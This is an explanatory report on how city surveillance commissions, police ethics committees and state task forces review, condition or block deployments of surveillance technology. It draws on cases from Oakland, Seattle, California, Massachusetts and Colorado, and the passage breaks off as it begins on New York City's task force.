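# How technology oversight boards approve, change or block deployments: their record and how to design one

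## What oversight boards are and how a review runs

A technology oversight board is a standing or temporary group that reviews a technology and advises or decides on its use. Its members include people from outside the organisation that wants to use the technology. Cities, police forces, legislatures and companies have set up such boards, mostly for tools that watch or identify people, such as facial recognition and licence plate readers. Licence plate readers are cameras that record passing vehicles' number plates with the time and place, and police can search the records. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, have since formed their own review bodies. A board reviews a technology's deployment, meaning its introduction into real use. This includes buying a tool, piloting it and extending it to a new purpose.

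Most of the record comes from American cities, where the boards grew out of a problem with purchasing.

### How police came to own tools their councils had not noticed

The Policing Project's *Oakland Prioritizes Front-End Accountability on Privacy and Surveillance* describes a common case in which a vendor pitches a tool to a police department and the department wins a federal grant that covers most or all of the cost. Officers then start using the tool with little thought from the city government and often without residents' knowledge. The grants date largely from the years after the September 2001 attacks, and hundreds of millions of dollars of that money went to surveillance equipment, according to the ACLU of Massachusetts' *Community Control Over Police Surveillance (CCOPS)*.

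*Surveillance Policy Making by Procurement* (Catherine Crump, 2016) gives the fullest account of this route, based on purchases in Seattle, Oakland and San Diego. No statute or regulation behind the grants in these cases required local elected officials to take part, and nobody had to write rules for using the equipment, so the purchases set policy by default.

In 2008, Seattle's city council authorised the police chief to accept about $3.6 million to train emergency crews for terrorist attacks. The police spent some $82,500 of it on a small drone, which the authorisation had not mentioned. Council members learned of the drone from the press in 2012, after a digital rights group sued for a federal list of drone operators. In May 2012, the council voted unanimously to accept federal money for a wireless network with thirty cameras. Police officials had told members that the cameras would watch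 port facilities and the shoreline, but some went up in downtown areas where many people lived and there was no port. The mayor ended the drone programme in February 2013 and suspended the network before anyone had switched it on.

Later that year Seattle passed the first surveillance ordinance in the United States. A surveillance ordinance is a city or county law that requires public review and approval of surveillance technology. Seattle's departments needed the council's consent before acquiring surveillance equipment, and the council also had to approve a written protocol for its use before they could deploy it. The law had wide exceptions. Police did not need the council's consent for temporary use in a criminal investigation based on reasonable suspicion, and software did not count as equipment. More than two years later, the police had not brought the council any purchases under the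 law. Crump could not tell whether the law had deterred them or whether the exceptions gave them all they needed.

She chose her three cities because journalists or campaigners had exposed a purchase in each and left a good public record. She warns that cases chosen this way cannot establish cause. The cases do show how a council can vote for something without knowing what it is.

### Oakland's Domain Awareness Center

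Rubber-stamping is approval by a process that could not, or in practice never does, change the result. Oakland came close to this with its Domain Awareness Center, a hub that would join up the cameras and sensors the city and its port already had. City staff told the council about the project early on, in a 2009 memorandum about a grant application. The application said the aim was to eventually establish a citywide system. In July 2010 a council committee approved $2.9 million in federal money in less than two minutes, without asking a question. The full council then passed it in a single vote along with dozens of other routine items.

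In July 2013, staff asked for up to $2 million more. Council member Dan Kalb asked whether all the cameras were on port property. The city's emergency manager replied that the center would also take in any cameras the city had, and the committee still approved the money. Residents noticed the exchange, and about a dozen spoke against the project at the next council meeting. By March 2014 there were 149 requests to speak. Crump thinks that Edward Snowden's disclosures about the National Security Agency, which had begun weeks before the 2013 hearing, probably made people more distrustful. Oakland also had a long history of police abuse, and many of the speakers were Muslims worried about surveillance since 2001. Staff added to the distrust by hiring a contractor in breach of a city ban on firms that do nuclear weapons work and by failing to draft the privacy policy that the council had ordered.

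On 4 March 2014 the council confined the center to the port. The vote was 5–4, and HSToday, a homeland security news site, reports that the mayor cast the deciding vote. The resolution, attached to Joe DeVries's staff report *Creation of a Privacy Advisory Commission* (2015), removed forty city traffic cameras from the system, along with the gunshot detectors outside the port area. It barred data sharing without a written agreement approved by the council, and new functions such as facial recognition without the council's express consent. The center could not start work until an advisory body had written a privacy policy.

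That vote produced both a block and conditions. A block means that a proposed or existing deployment does not go ahead, as when the council refused the citywide system. A condition is a change or limit that a board or council attaches to its approval, and the council attached several to its approval of the port center. Oakland had no oversight board at the time. Public pressure and a one-vote margin stopped the citywide plan, so the city's best-known block is not evidence of what its board can do.

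The board grew out of a temporary committee that met 18 times in its first six months. The council unanimously adopted the committee's policy for the port center in June 2015. It also asked the committee to write rules for a thermal camera on a police aircraft, which took only two meetings. DeVries cited that speed as evidence of what an existing body could do. In January 2016 the council created a permanent Privacy Advisory Commission, whose first task was to draft a surveillance ordinance, and the council passed the ordinance in May 2018. Crump admired the temporary committee but doubted that many cities could copy it, because it relied on residents willing to spend their evenings and weekends in meetings.

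### The model bill and its spread

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) began a national campaign for such laws in 2016, called Community Control Over Police Surveillance (CCOPS). Chad Marlow, the ACLU lawyer behind it, counted 21 laws covering more than 17 million residents after Dayton and Detroit passed theirs. The ACLU of Georgia now counts 26, covering nearly 18 million. Many places still buy surveillance technology before they have a policy for it. In Eugene, Oregon, the technology was already in use when the city council decided in March 2026, after months of protest by residents, to discuss a surveillance policy, as Corsetti (2026) reports in *City Council looks to develop surveillance technology policy by end of 2026*.

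The campaign's template is the ACLU's *An Act To Promote Transparency and Protect Civil Rights and Civil Liberties* (2024). Under the model bill, a department needs the council's approval before it seeks money for a new surveillance tool, acquires one, puts one to a new use or signs an agreement to share one. The department must publish an impact report and a use policy at least 21 days before the hearing. The report describes the technology, its costs and its likely effects on rights. The policy sets binding rules on who may use an approved technology, for what, and how long data are kept. The council may approve the proposal only if its benefits outweigh its costs, it will safeguard civil liberties and civil rights, and the use will not discriminate or fall more heavily on any one community.

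Enacted laws follow this outline fairly closely. *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, found that most require an impact report and a use policy, and almost all require a vote by an elected body. Many also require annual reports, and several let people sue over violations.

The model bill's community advisory committee gives the council general principles and a yearly assessment of which groups bear the burden of surveillance. The bill does not include a board that examines each proposal, so a city that wants outsiders to examine every tool has to add that step, as Oakland did.

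### Four kinds of board

| Kind of board | Who appoints it | Who receives its advice | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| City privacy commission | The mayor, the council or both | The city council | The city council |
| Police ethics committee | The force, the official who oversees it, or both | The chief officer, and often that official | The chief officer |
| Temporary task force | The council, legislature or executive that wants the advice | The same body | The same body |
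| Company advisory board | The company's management | Management | Management |

City privacy commissions usually work under a surveillance ordinance and review proposals one at a time. DeVries proposed that Oakland's have nine members, including at least six residents, and that the mayor appoint the members with the council's approval. Police ethics committees are more familiar in Britain. In the West Midlands of England, one advises the chief constable and the elected police commissioner on the force's data projects. A temporary task force gets a single question and a deadline, and dissolves after it reports. Oakland's 2014 committee was a task force of this kind, and the council members chose its members and voted on its draft. Company boards advise the firm that makes the technology. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an ethics board that did this.

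For each board, the table's last column names a different body. Boards of all four kinds normally have advisory power, which means they can make recommendations but the deciding body may ignore them. A board with binding power can stop a deployment by withholding its approval. Even supporters confuse the two. The ACLU of Northern California's *Oakland Becomes Latest Municipality to Reclaim Local Control Over Surveillance Technologies* announced that surveillance technology would now need the approval of both the commission and the council, but the law only lets the commission make a recommendation.

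### One review from start to finish

Oakland's procedure is typical of ordinances that include a commission. The steps below follow Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021).

A review starts when city staff notify the commission's chair, which they must do before they apply for a grant or invite proposals from vendors. The commission discusses the idea at its next meeting and may support it, object, ask for changes or do nothing. If it makes no recommendation, staff may carry on. Early notice matters because, as Crump points out, once a city has won a grant, a council faces a yes-or-no vote on free equipment and has little room to suggest something else.

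Staff then write the impact report. They must describe the tool's purpose, cost and likely effects, the alternatives they considered and why each falls short, and how the tool has performed elsewhere, including known failures and abuses. A draft use policy accompanies the report and covers who may see the data, when the city deletes it, which outside agencies may have it, and the penalties for a breach.

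Both documents go to the commission at a public meeting. For example, the agenda in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *APR 4 Meeting Packet* (2019) allowed twenty minutes for a police proposal for remote cameras. Observers from the Policing Project watched the commissioners question how residents would benefit, point out boilerplate that left the permitted uses unclear, and ask how long the police would store the data. The debate over live-streaming cameras continued in May, when CityLab attended. One draft limited them to undercover work and to events likely to draw at least 10,000 people and national attention. The police representative wanted them for smaller gatherings too, and said that an exact number did not suit the nature of policing. The commission's chair, Brian Hofer, suggested listing specific cases, such as intelligence that a group with a history of violence would attend.

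The commission then has ninety days to recommend that the council adopt, modify or reject the use policy. If it misses the deadline, staff may take the policy to the council without a recommendation.

The council votes at a public meeting after considering the commission's recommendation. It may approve a tool only if it finds that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs, that people's rights and liberties will be protected, and that no cheaper or less intrusive alternative would work as well. The City of Oakland's *Privacy Advisory Commission* lists approved documents for tools including licence plate readers, drones and aircraft-mounted cameras. The council also passed a *Resolution Approving the Oakland Police Department (OPD) Live Stream Transmitter Use Policy*. A favourable vote may not end the process. In December 2025 the council voted 7–1 to keep a network of nearly 300 vehicle-tracking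 cameras, but the contract had still not been executed the following August, according to the Oakland Review of Books' *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (2026).

After approval, a technology is subject to renewal review, a scheduled decision on whether it may stay in use. Staff report every year on how they used the tool, what it cost, which outside bodies received its data, what complaints came in and whether anyone broke the policy. The commission then recommends that use continue, stop or change. The council weighs the costs and benefits again, and if it reverses its earlier finding, staff must stop using the tool.

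### Three questions to ask of any board

What an oversight board can stop depends on which tools and agencies must come before it. Seattle's first ordinance did not cover software. In San Diego, a regional law enforcement authority ran the facial recognition system that Crump studied. It began developing the system with federal money in 2007, and the public did not learn of it until 2013. A board answerable to one city council would have had no power over that authority.

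The San Diego authority had an oversight committee whose voting members were six elected representatives and nine people from law enforcement. A subcommittee held the real power, and all its members except the district attorney were law enforcement officers. Boards can also have industry seats, held by people who work for, are paid by or represent companies that gain from the deployment.

If Oakland's board rejects a tool, the city council must consider the rejection but may still approve the tool. Under the City of Berkeley's code, the city manager may go ahead with a use policy even if the Police Review Commission opposes it or doesn't respond, but the manager still needs the council's approval before the city acquires or uses the technology.

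## How often boards have blocked a deployment

Boards and councils have seldom refused a surveillance tool outright. The closest available figure to a refusal rate comes from *Surveillance Ordinance Facts in California* (2022), which covers the seven California jurisdictions that had surveillance ordinances on 6 January 2022. Together, they had permanently rejected one proposal and sent several others back to staff for more analysis or a redrafted policy. None had ordered an agency to stop using equipment it already owned.

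### Working out a rate

The tally doesn't include the total number of proposals, but its figures suggest there were roughly 190. Santa Clara County had introduced use policies covering more than 130 types of technology, and the other six jurisdictions averaged about 10 policies each. One rejection in roughly 190 proposals is a rate of about 0.5%.

This figure is rough because it adds types of technology in one place to policies in the others, and some of those policies may still have been waiting for a vote. Santa Clara County accounts for two-thirds of the total and is not among the four places where a citizens' commission reportedly took part, so most of the 190 came before elected supervisors without an oversight board in between. The tally does not give the location of the one rejection. If it was outside Santa Clara County, the rate elsewhere was about 1 in 60, and a second rejection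 there would have doubled it.

Many tools were still waiting for a decision. In *Using Community Control and Oversight Laws to Resist and Abolish Police Surveillance*, the legal scholar Vincent Southerland examined four cities with boards, namely Seattle, Oakland, Berkeley and San Francisco. More than two years after San Francisco passed its ordinance, only two of the 44 surveillance technologies listed by its police had an approved policy. The law let the police keep using the other 42 in the meantime. When no city orders police to stop using old equipment, it may be partly because nobody has ruled on it yet.

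The tally comes from advocates who wanted Portland, Oregon, to adopt an ordinance and a privacy commission. They drew on an analysis by Secure Justice, a campaign group whose executive director, Brian Hofer, chaired Oakland's commission. A low refusal count helped their case because it reassured city officials that the process would not get in their way. They also noted that no employee had been disciplined under the seven ordinances, and took this as a sign that staff were following the rules. The absence of discipline is weak evidence of compliance, because Hofer himself had sued Oakland a few months earlier, alleging that the police and the city attorney had broken the surveillance ordinance by withholding documents he had requested two years before, according to The Oaklandside's *Lauded as a national model, some question whether Oakland's privacy commission is working* (2021).

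### What the national surveys counted

Mailyn Fidler's *Local Police Surveillance and the Administrative Fourth Amendment* (2020) was the first broad assessment of American local surveillance laws. She compared 14 localities' rules on approvals, vendor contracts and enforcement, and searched council records for signs that anyone was applying them. In a summary article, *Fourteen Places Have Passed Local Surveillance Laws. Here's How They're Doing* (2020), she classed seven localities as active and four as inactive. Madison and New York had passed their laws too recently to judge, and she could not verify what had happened in Nashville.

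A city could count as "active" without having decided on a single tool. Cambridge, Berkeley and San Francisco were classed as active although they had so far put only the reporting into practice. Santa Clara County, Oakland and Davis had approved purchases or use policies, required revisions and completed annual reports. Seattle had approved tools and begun annual reporting. The four inactive places were mostly smaller, and Fidler thought they might have bought nothing. In Yellow Springs, Ohio, a village of about 3,700 people, she found no record of new surveillance equipment since the law passed, but she allowed that the village could have acquired some without following the procedure.

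Fidler did find cases in which the process stopped something. Berkeley's city manager tried to bypass the review required by the ordinance and acquire a system that takes panoramic pictures of streets. The mayor and several council members objected, and the purchase went back for review. By the time Southerland looked at Berkeley, its police review commission had approved all four technologies it had considered, including a vehicle-mounted street camera. The objections delayed the purchase but did not keep the technology out of the city.

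A second survey, *New CCOPS on the Beat* (DeGroff and Cahn, 2021), covered 15 laws on acquiring or using surveillance technology and includes no case of a board or council refusing a proposed tool outright. It was published by the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.), a New York campaign group. DeGroff and Cahn reported that Oakland had approved seven technologies and that the board of the Bay Area's BART rail system had approved others at two meetings in 2019. Their examples of pushback were requests for more information, rejected reports and limits on use. In Cambridge, a council committee debated whether the police's tools worked and asked for yearly figures on the gunshot detection system, including how many arrests it led to and how many shots it missed. DeGroff and Cahn thought the laws had improved transparency but that their full effect was still unknown.

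Seattle's record is similar. By September 2021, its council had approved eight police technologies, and Southerland found that it had rejected none of those it had reviewed.

### Later figures: California's military equipment law

A newer state law should have produced far better data. California's Assembly Bill 481 (AB 481), passed in 2021, requires elected bodies to approve their police's military equipment, which includes drones, armoured vehicles, robots, tear gas and some rifles. The law covers every local police agency in the state, including school, transit and park district police, according to the ACLU of Northern California and American Friends Service Committee's *AB 481 Requirements and Implementation Regarding Military Equipment* (2025). Equipment already in use also needs approval, and the elected body must review it every year. According to the California State Assembly's analysis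 of the bill, a council that finds equipment in breach of the law's standards must either refuse to renew its authorisation or require changes to the policy on its use.

That should mean hundreds of yes-or-no decisions a year. Nobody appears to have published a statewide count, and one would be hard to compile from the public records. For *California law enforcement agency compliance with AB 481*, Lindsay-Poland and Tu (2026) checked the websites of all 58 county sheriffs and the 50 largest city police departments. Only seven sheriffs and 16 police departments, about a fifth of the total, had posted both a policy and a full run of annual reports since 2022. At least 12 agencies had posted no annual report, and some documents labelled as reports were only lists of equipment. These figures do not measure how often councils refused approval.

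News reports supply individual votes, nearly all of them approvals:

- Los Angeles voted 8–4 to let its police keep foam-bullet launchers and tear gas, as LAist reported.
- Santa Ana affirmed its policy by 4–3, also according to LAist. A police commander there had admitted at a public meeting that the department was two years out of compliance with the law.
- Chico approved a list of possible purchases worth more than $1.3 million by 4–3, according to ChicoSol's *Chico PD gets military equipment proposal through Council*. The list included three drones and seven patrol rifles.
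- Richmond's council discussed its equipment report for more than two hours and then ran out of time to vote, as described in Grandview Independent's *Richmond council leaves police equipment report unresolved after meeting*.

Reporters tend to cover contested votes, so these cases cannot be treated as typical of the state. They do show that a single vote can decide an approval, as in Chico, where the vote was 4–3. A refusal rate counts that result the same as a unanimous approval.

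### What a refusal rate leaves out

Agencies may drop an idea because they expect opposition. Minutes don't record that decision, and Southerland concedes that in many cases nobody will ever know why police went without a tool. But a lack of proposals can also mean that officers are bypassing the board. Seattle's refusal rate, for example, would not reflect either of two such cases. Police there acquired Geofeedia, social media monitoring software, without telling the people the law required them to tell, as Fidler recounts. Later, a detective used Clearview AI, a facial recognition service, without any of the required approvals.

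Other proposals are dropped during review. In March 2020 Oakland's commission began questioning a $75,000 grant to put cameras on private property in Chinatown and share the footage with police. By May 2021 it had made clear that it could not recommend the grant. The following month it heard that the proposal had been dropped and that the money would go to street lighting instead. This counts as a block, even though the council never voted the cameras down.

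More often, a proposal passes after being changed. The American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation that campaigns against police militarisation, describes several cases from the first year of AB 481. Oakland's police wanted to keep the option of using a robot to kill, but after a news article about this, they rewrote the draft policy to forbid lethal use. In Richmond, the police and city attorneys narrowed the authorised uses of assault rifles and tear gas, and removed permission to use flashbangs on people in a mental health crisis. Alameda County's sheriff wanted more pepper-ball launchers for a jail, on top of the 114 he already had, until a county supervisor who usually supported him said he would vote against any policy that included them. The committee is describing its own campaigns and has reason to claim credit. Even so, a count of final votes would miss these changes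 and show only that elected bodies approved the policies.

Requests can also shrink from one year to the next. In Sacramento, police asked for $95,000 of new equipment, about a quarter of the $360,000 they had requested a year earlier, according to Davis Vanguard's *Sacramento City Council OK's New 'Military Equipment Policy,' Purchase of Drones, Grenades*. CapRadio's *Sacramento City Council unanimously approves military equipment policy for the first time* (2024) reports that the council also thanked the department for adopting earlier recommendations. Police may have asked for less because of criticism or because they needed less that year, and a record of unanimous approvals would not show which.

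While a review lasts, a new tool stays off the streets, but the police keep using any tool they already have. Oakland's police went on using their licence plate readers while the city's commission reviewed them. The commission took up the readers in March 2019 and was still reviewing them in early 2021.

Old equipment also distorts the refusal rate, because a new ordinance brings a backlog of tools already in use. Davis, for example, approved policies for body cameras, parking enforcement plate readers and phone-searching tools that its police already had. Southerland argues that a council finds it easier to approve a tool officers already have than to stop the purchase of a new one. A board that has reviewed fifty old tools and two new proposals has had only two chances to act before any money was spent. Its refusal rate should be calculated separately for existing tools and new proposals.

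The California tally also excludes the facial recognition bans in San Francisco, Oakland and Berkeley because they were not responses to a proposal. DeGroff and Cahn counted 13 such bans across the country, many with exceptions for information that police receive from others. Most of these came from legislators, but Oakland's board was directly involved in two of its city's bans. It recommended the facial recognition ban in 2019. The next year, while reviewing a crime analysis tool, it discovered a function for predicting crime and proposed a ban on predictive policing, which the council adopted in January 2021. Together, those bans probably stopped more deployments than any single refusal could have.

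### A scale for coding a board's minutes

Readers can judge a particular board better by classifying each item in its minutes on the scale below, which runs from no effect to a complete block.

| Outcome | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | The board approves the proposal as the agency wrote it |
| Clarified | The board changes the wording, but the agency can still do everything it proposed |
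| Conditioned | The board adds a limit or a duty, such as a shorter retention period or a notice each time officers use the tool |
| Part blocked | One function, place or purchase drops out and the rest goes ahead |
| Blocked | The deployment does not go ahead; note whether someone refused, withdrew, suspended or ended it |
| Pending | The board postpones the item or sends it back; replace this code when the item returns |

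A few rules keep the results honest:

- Code the board's recommendation and the final decision separately. An advisory board can recommend a block that never happens.
- Mark whether the tool was new or already in use.
- Keep annual reports apart from proposals. Rejecting a thin report is useful oversight, but it does not stop a deployment.
- If the minutes show that a policy changed but not how, choose "clarified".
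- Have two people code the items independently and compare their answers, because the line between a clarification and a condition is often a matter of judgement.

The next table applies the scale to ten items from the minutes of the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission. The first seven come from Southerland's notes, the camera policy from the commission's *Minutes* (2023), and the last two from its *Draft Meeting Minutes* (2024).

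| Date | Proposal | What happened at the commission | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2019 | Data collection in fire safety inspections | Approved with edits, including a rule that inspectors need consent to take photographs inside a property | Conditioned |
| Mar 2020 | Police live-streaming cameras | Approved with a duty to give written notice whenever police use them to watch protected activity | Conditioned |
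| May–Sept 2020 | Police data system from Forensic Logic | Sent to a small working group, then adopted in revised form | Clarified |
| June 2020 | Police drones | Approved for models with only the permitted capabilities, and with grant money only | Conditioned |
| Feb 2021 | Licence plate readers already in use | Recommended a two-year prohibition | Blocked (suspension recommended) |
| Mar 2020–June 2021 | Chinatown camera grant | Opposed; the proposal did not go ahead | Blocked (withdrawn) |
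| Sept 2021 | Body cameras | Approved with conditions on activation, buffering time and training | Conditioned |
| June 2023 | Surveillance camera policy | Moved forward with edits on who may view footage and on data sharing | Clarified |
| June 2024 | Change of vendor for an existing type of tool | Approved with one abstention | Unchanged |
| June 2024 | Analysis of phone call records | Amended so that staff delete data after the final right to appeal | Conditioned |

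One item passed unchanged, two received clarifications, five received conditions, and the commission opposed two. The final result needs its own column because the two opposed items ended differently. Police kept using the plate readers after the commission formally recommended against them, and a revised policy for the readers was on the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2026) more than five years later. The Chinatown cameras did not go ahead, although there was never a formal refusal.

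These proportions almost certainly understate Oakland's rate of unchanged approvals, because Southerland picked most of the examples to illustrate how a board can limit technology. A fair test would take every item over a fixed period of at least a year. The conditions also did not all limit the technology. The body camera changes, such as a longer buffer, meant the cameras would capture more footage, which a reader worried about surveillance might count as a loss.

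### Does a low refusal rate mean rubber-stamping?

Research ethics boards, which review studies on human subjects before the research begins, show why a low refusal rate is hard to interpret. In the United States their decisions are binding, and federal rules let them approve a study, require changes before approving it, or reject it. A researcher who is told that a consent form is misleading has a strong reason to rewrite it, since the study cannot start otherwise. A low refusal rate could therefore come from a strict board whose applicants fix their proposals, or from a careless board that never looks closely. The share of proposals that changed during review would help distinguish the two, but none of the surveys of surveillance ordinances counted it.

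Unlike a researcher facing an ethics board, an agency facing an advisory surveillance board can decline to make the changes it requests and ask the council to approve the deployment anyway. An advisory board's low refusal rate is therefore reassuring only if the agency or the council usually accepts what the board asks for.

Southerland makes the fullest case for suspicion. He starts from the view that policing harms Black people and other communities of colour, and that technology extends its reach. He argues that a review process can make this worse by letting officials answer complaints by saying that the community vetted the tool and its representatives approved it. He finds little evidence that the laws, apart from outright bans, have been central to stopping police technology. In the four cities he studied, police were still using most of the same tools as before, now with the city's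 approval and usually the board's. Some campaigners, including the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition in Los Angeles, conclude that the effort of building such a process would be better spent on dismantling surveillance.

Southerland accepts much of this criticism but wants to keep the laws, mainly because he thinks the process gives outsiders information about surveillance and an opportunity to oppose it. In Seattle, the required inventory revealed that the transport department was tracking phones and other devices through their wi-fi signals, which at least one member of the city's review group had not known. The discovery that the detective had used Clearview AI helped campaigners win a county ban on government facial recognition. The published version of his article, *The Master's Tools and a Mission* (2023), still counts the laws among the tools that opponents of police surveillance should use.

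Supporters see improving proposals as the main purpose of oversight. *Surveillance Ordinance Facts in California* reports that comments from the public and outside experts usually lead to several amendments before a policy passes. It quotes Michael Ford, who managed Oakland's parking and mobility programmes and took several tools through the commission. Ford said the required topics made his staff and vendors deal with matters they might have overlooked, and the commission's endorsement helped his proposals "sail through the City Council with unanimous votes". Darren Pytel, the police chief in Davis, said the council had approved most of what his department requested, and that the real goal had been to disclose what equipment the department had.

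People promoting the model selected these testimonials, which come from officials whose proposals mostly passed. Ford's remark also fits Southerland's account fairly well. An endorsement that gets a proposal through the council is valuable if the board improved the policy, but harmful if it only made the policy look respectable. The disagreement is over whether the boards' changes alter what agencies do.

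Some evidence suggests that oversight can limit how police use a technology. Oakland police used cell-site simulators, devices that imitate a phone mast to track phones, three times in 2017, always in homicide investigations. Baltimore's log for 2014 ran to more than 30 pages, and only about 14% of the uses concerned homicides. Fidler offers this comparison as a hopeful anecdote and notes that the two cities differ in many ways. Nobody has shown that Oakland's ordinance caused the difference.

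Oakland's commission found that police had not carried out regular audits of their plate readers, documented requests to share the data or given the council annual reports, so the written conditions had little effect. Berkeley's commission recorded almost none of its reasoning. In its annual report, it wrote only that it had reviewed the policies "with the balancing test in mind" and submitted its input. Outsiders cannot tell from such a record whether a board asked searching questions.

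The practical test is to compare the agency's first draft with the policy the council adopted, then look for proof that officers followed the changes. In Seattle, police plate readers scanned about 37,000 plates a day. The city's review group asked for searches to be limited to criminal investigations and for the police to keep data for 45 days instead of 90. The final policy restricted access to specific criminal investigations, but the council kept the 90-day period.

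## Choosing between a temporary task force and a standing board

A task force studies a technology and reports to whoever appointed it. Its report can shape a law, but its members cannot stop a deployment, and police may keep using the technology while they meet. A standing board such as Oakland's reviews each proposal before the council votes. Massachusetts, Colorado and New York City each chose a task force, and the results ranged from a detailed plan for a law to no recommendations.

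### Massachusetts: thirteen recommendations, still not law

In 2020, Massachusetts legislators tried to ban police from using facial recognition except with a warrant in an emergency. Governor Charlie Baker refused to sign that part of their police reform bill. According to CommonWealth Beacon, the final law was a compromise that put milder limits on police searches and created a commission to study the subject further.

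The limits took effect on 1 July 2021, while the commission was meeting. Police who want to identify someone by their face must send a written request to the state police, the registry of motor vehicles or the FBI. They need a court order, except in an emergency or to identify a dead person. A judge can grant the order if there are reasonable grounds to believe the search will produce information relevant to a criminal investigation. This is a lower standard than the probable cause needed for a warrant.

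According to the *Final Report* (2022) of the Special Commission to Evaluate Government Use of Facial Recognition Technology in the Commonwealth, the legislature asked the commission to survey government use of the technology, examine its accuracy for people of different races, genders and ages, and recommend rules. The commission's 21 members included five legislators, four professors, two police chiefs, a state police major, a district attorney, and representatives of the ACLU, the NAACP and the public defenders. They met eight times between April and December 2021 and streamed the meetings online.

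The commission surveyed 357 local police forces, along with prosecutors and the state police, about their use of facial recognition. Of the 166 offices whose answers it tallied, 131 did not use it and had no plans to, nine were using it, and eleven had used or tested it and stopped. About 200 local forces never answered, so the number of users may have been higher. Fourteen agencies answered a second survey, and apart from the state police, none of them had standards for using the technology. Most let whoever ran the search judge the quality of the image and the accuracy of the match.

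The law also entitled the commission to receive the state public safety office's figures on searches. The commission asked for an update in October 2021 but had received no reply by the end of the year, although one of its members was an adviser from that office.

The commission had time to hear both sides argue over the same evidence, a dispute that a city board with twenty minutes for an agenda item could hardly sort out. A federal study had found that many algorithms wrongly matched Asian and African American faces far more often than white ones, in some cases 10 to 100 times as often. Rank One Computing, which sells facial recognition software, pointed out that the study found the differences "undetectable" in the best systems. The ACLU of Massachusetts replied that the testers had used standardised photographs, such as mugshots, and that poor surveillance images would widen the gaps.

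The commission made 13 recommendations. Only the state police would run searches or ask the FBI to run them. Each search would require a warrant based on probable cause that the person in the image had committed a felony, except in emergencies or to identify the dead. Police would not be allowed to use the technology to track people or read their emotions, and prosecutors would have to tell defendants when the technology had identified them. The commission did not get far enough on schools and airports to propose specific rules.

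Fifteen members, including the state police major, voted for the report. Both police chiefs, the district attorney and one professor voted against it, and two members abstained. The commission argued that a warrant rule would not unduly burden investigations because four-fifths of the responding police departments neither used the technology nor planned to. This is a weak argument, since the burden would fall on the departments that did use it. The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, made a better argument when it told the commission that police mostly search for people photographed while committing a crime, so showing probable cause should not be hard.

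In July 2022 the Massachusetts House voted 149–4 to write the special commission's recommendations into law (WAMC, *Legislation would set limits on use of facial recognition technology*, 2022). At the end of that month a Senate committee produced its own version, *Bill to regulate face surveillance* (Massachusetts Legislature, 2022). The Senate gave the legislation initial approval, but it never reached the governor (ACLU of Massachusetts, 2023). In February 2024 a committee recommended another bill, *An Act to implement the recommendations of the special commission* (Massachusetts Legislature, 2024), which also did not become law. Legislators were hearing testimony on the same proposals in July 2025 (New England Public Media, 2025). On 24 November 2026 the Senate's 2025 version of the act was still with its Ways and Means committee, 14 months after the committee received it. The House's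 version went to that chamber's Ways and Means committee in October 2025 and was still there in August 2026.

Police searches had fallen in the meantime, probably because of the limits in the 2020 law. Before the law, the registry of motor vehicles ran hundreds of searches a year for local, state and federal agencies, according to records described in the ACLU of Massachusetts' *Facial Recognition & COPLINK at the Northampton PD*. In the year from September 2021, the state police received eight requests, none of which produced a match, according to the Massachusetts Executive Office of Public Safety and Security's *Facial Recognition Annual Report* (2022). These figures are only roughly comparable because the older one includes searches for federal immigration agencies. The state police also could not give a usable count for 2020 because they had not separated searches for unknown people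 from checks for licence fraud, as the office's *Facial Recognition Searches* explains.

Use has grown since the commission reported. The office's *Facial Recognition Annual Report* (2023) lists 14 requests to the state police over 13 months, and the 2024 report lists 45, also over 13 months. Two requests appear in both. The increase may only reflect officers' growing familiarity with the new procedure. The 2024 list includes a request about shoplifting, which the commission's felony rule would probably have barred.

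### Colorado: a task force that changed its subject

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 22-113* (2022) created a task force to study how much state and local agencies were using facial recognition and recommend how much the state should allow. It had 15 seats, including some for legislators, prosecutors, police, a civil liberties group and a business professional who knew the products. Someone from the Security Industry Association held this last seat, which represented industry. The task force had to meet at least every four months and report by 1 October 2023.

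The task force met three times before it reported, with gaps of more than five months and more than seven months between meetings. Its *2023 Annual Report* came out on 19 December, 11 weeks late, and contained no findings, recommendations or legislative proposals. The seats for a lawyer specialising in facial recognition law and for the criminal defence bar were vacant. At the meeting that December, members discussed the technology's use in schools but also spent time on deepfakes and ChatGPT.

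The members met again for 76 minutes in February 2024. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Staff Summary of Meeting* (2024) records a discussion of looser restrictions for schools, the cost of storing agencies' reports centrally, and three pending bills, but no recommendation. Eight members attended in March, when the same two seats were still vacant, according to the Colorado Legislative Council Staff.

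In June 2024 the state turned the group into an Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force with 26 members, up from 17 in the original version of the bill. Some critics thought the bill made the group too large and its scope too broad, while others complained that it left out key industries (Colorado Politics, *Colorado legislation to expand size, scope of facial recognition task force*, 2024). The 2022 law had already asked members whether they should study other kinds of AI, but the legislature widened the subject before it had an answer to its original question. According to the Colorado General Assembly's fiscal note (2024), the wider scope was not expected to add much work for the staff.

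Police could keep using facial recognition while the task force met. In 2022 they often asked the state's motor vehicle department to run searches, according to Colorado Public Radio (2022). The task force's report does not give the number of agencies or searches, so readers cannot tell from it whether use grew.

Colorado's existing rules come from the 2022 law itself. An agency that uses facial recognition, or wants to, must file a notice and write an accountability report, which resembles an impact report and includes a use policy. It must hold at least three public meetings before finalising the report, and post the report at least 90 days before using the technology. The law also temporarily barred public schools from signing new facial recognition contracts. The reporting rules were still in the state code in May 2026, according to Public.Law's *C.R.S. Section 24-18-302*, but they may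 be less effective than they look, because in February 2024 the task force was still discussing who should keep the notices.

### New York City: assessing systems without a full list

New York's task force had a much wider subject. Local Law 49, a 2018 city law, required it to study automated decision systems, including those used to assess child safety and classify people in jail. City officials and outside experts served on it as volunteers for 18 months (PoliticsNY, *Governing by Algorithms*, 2019).

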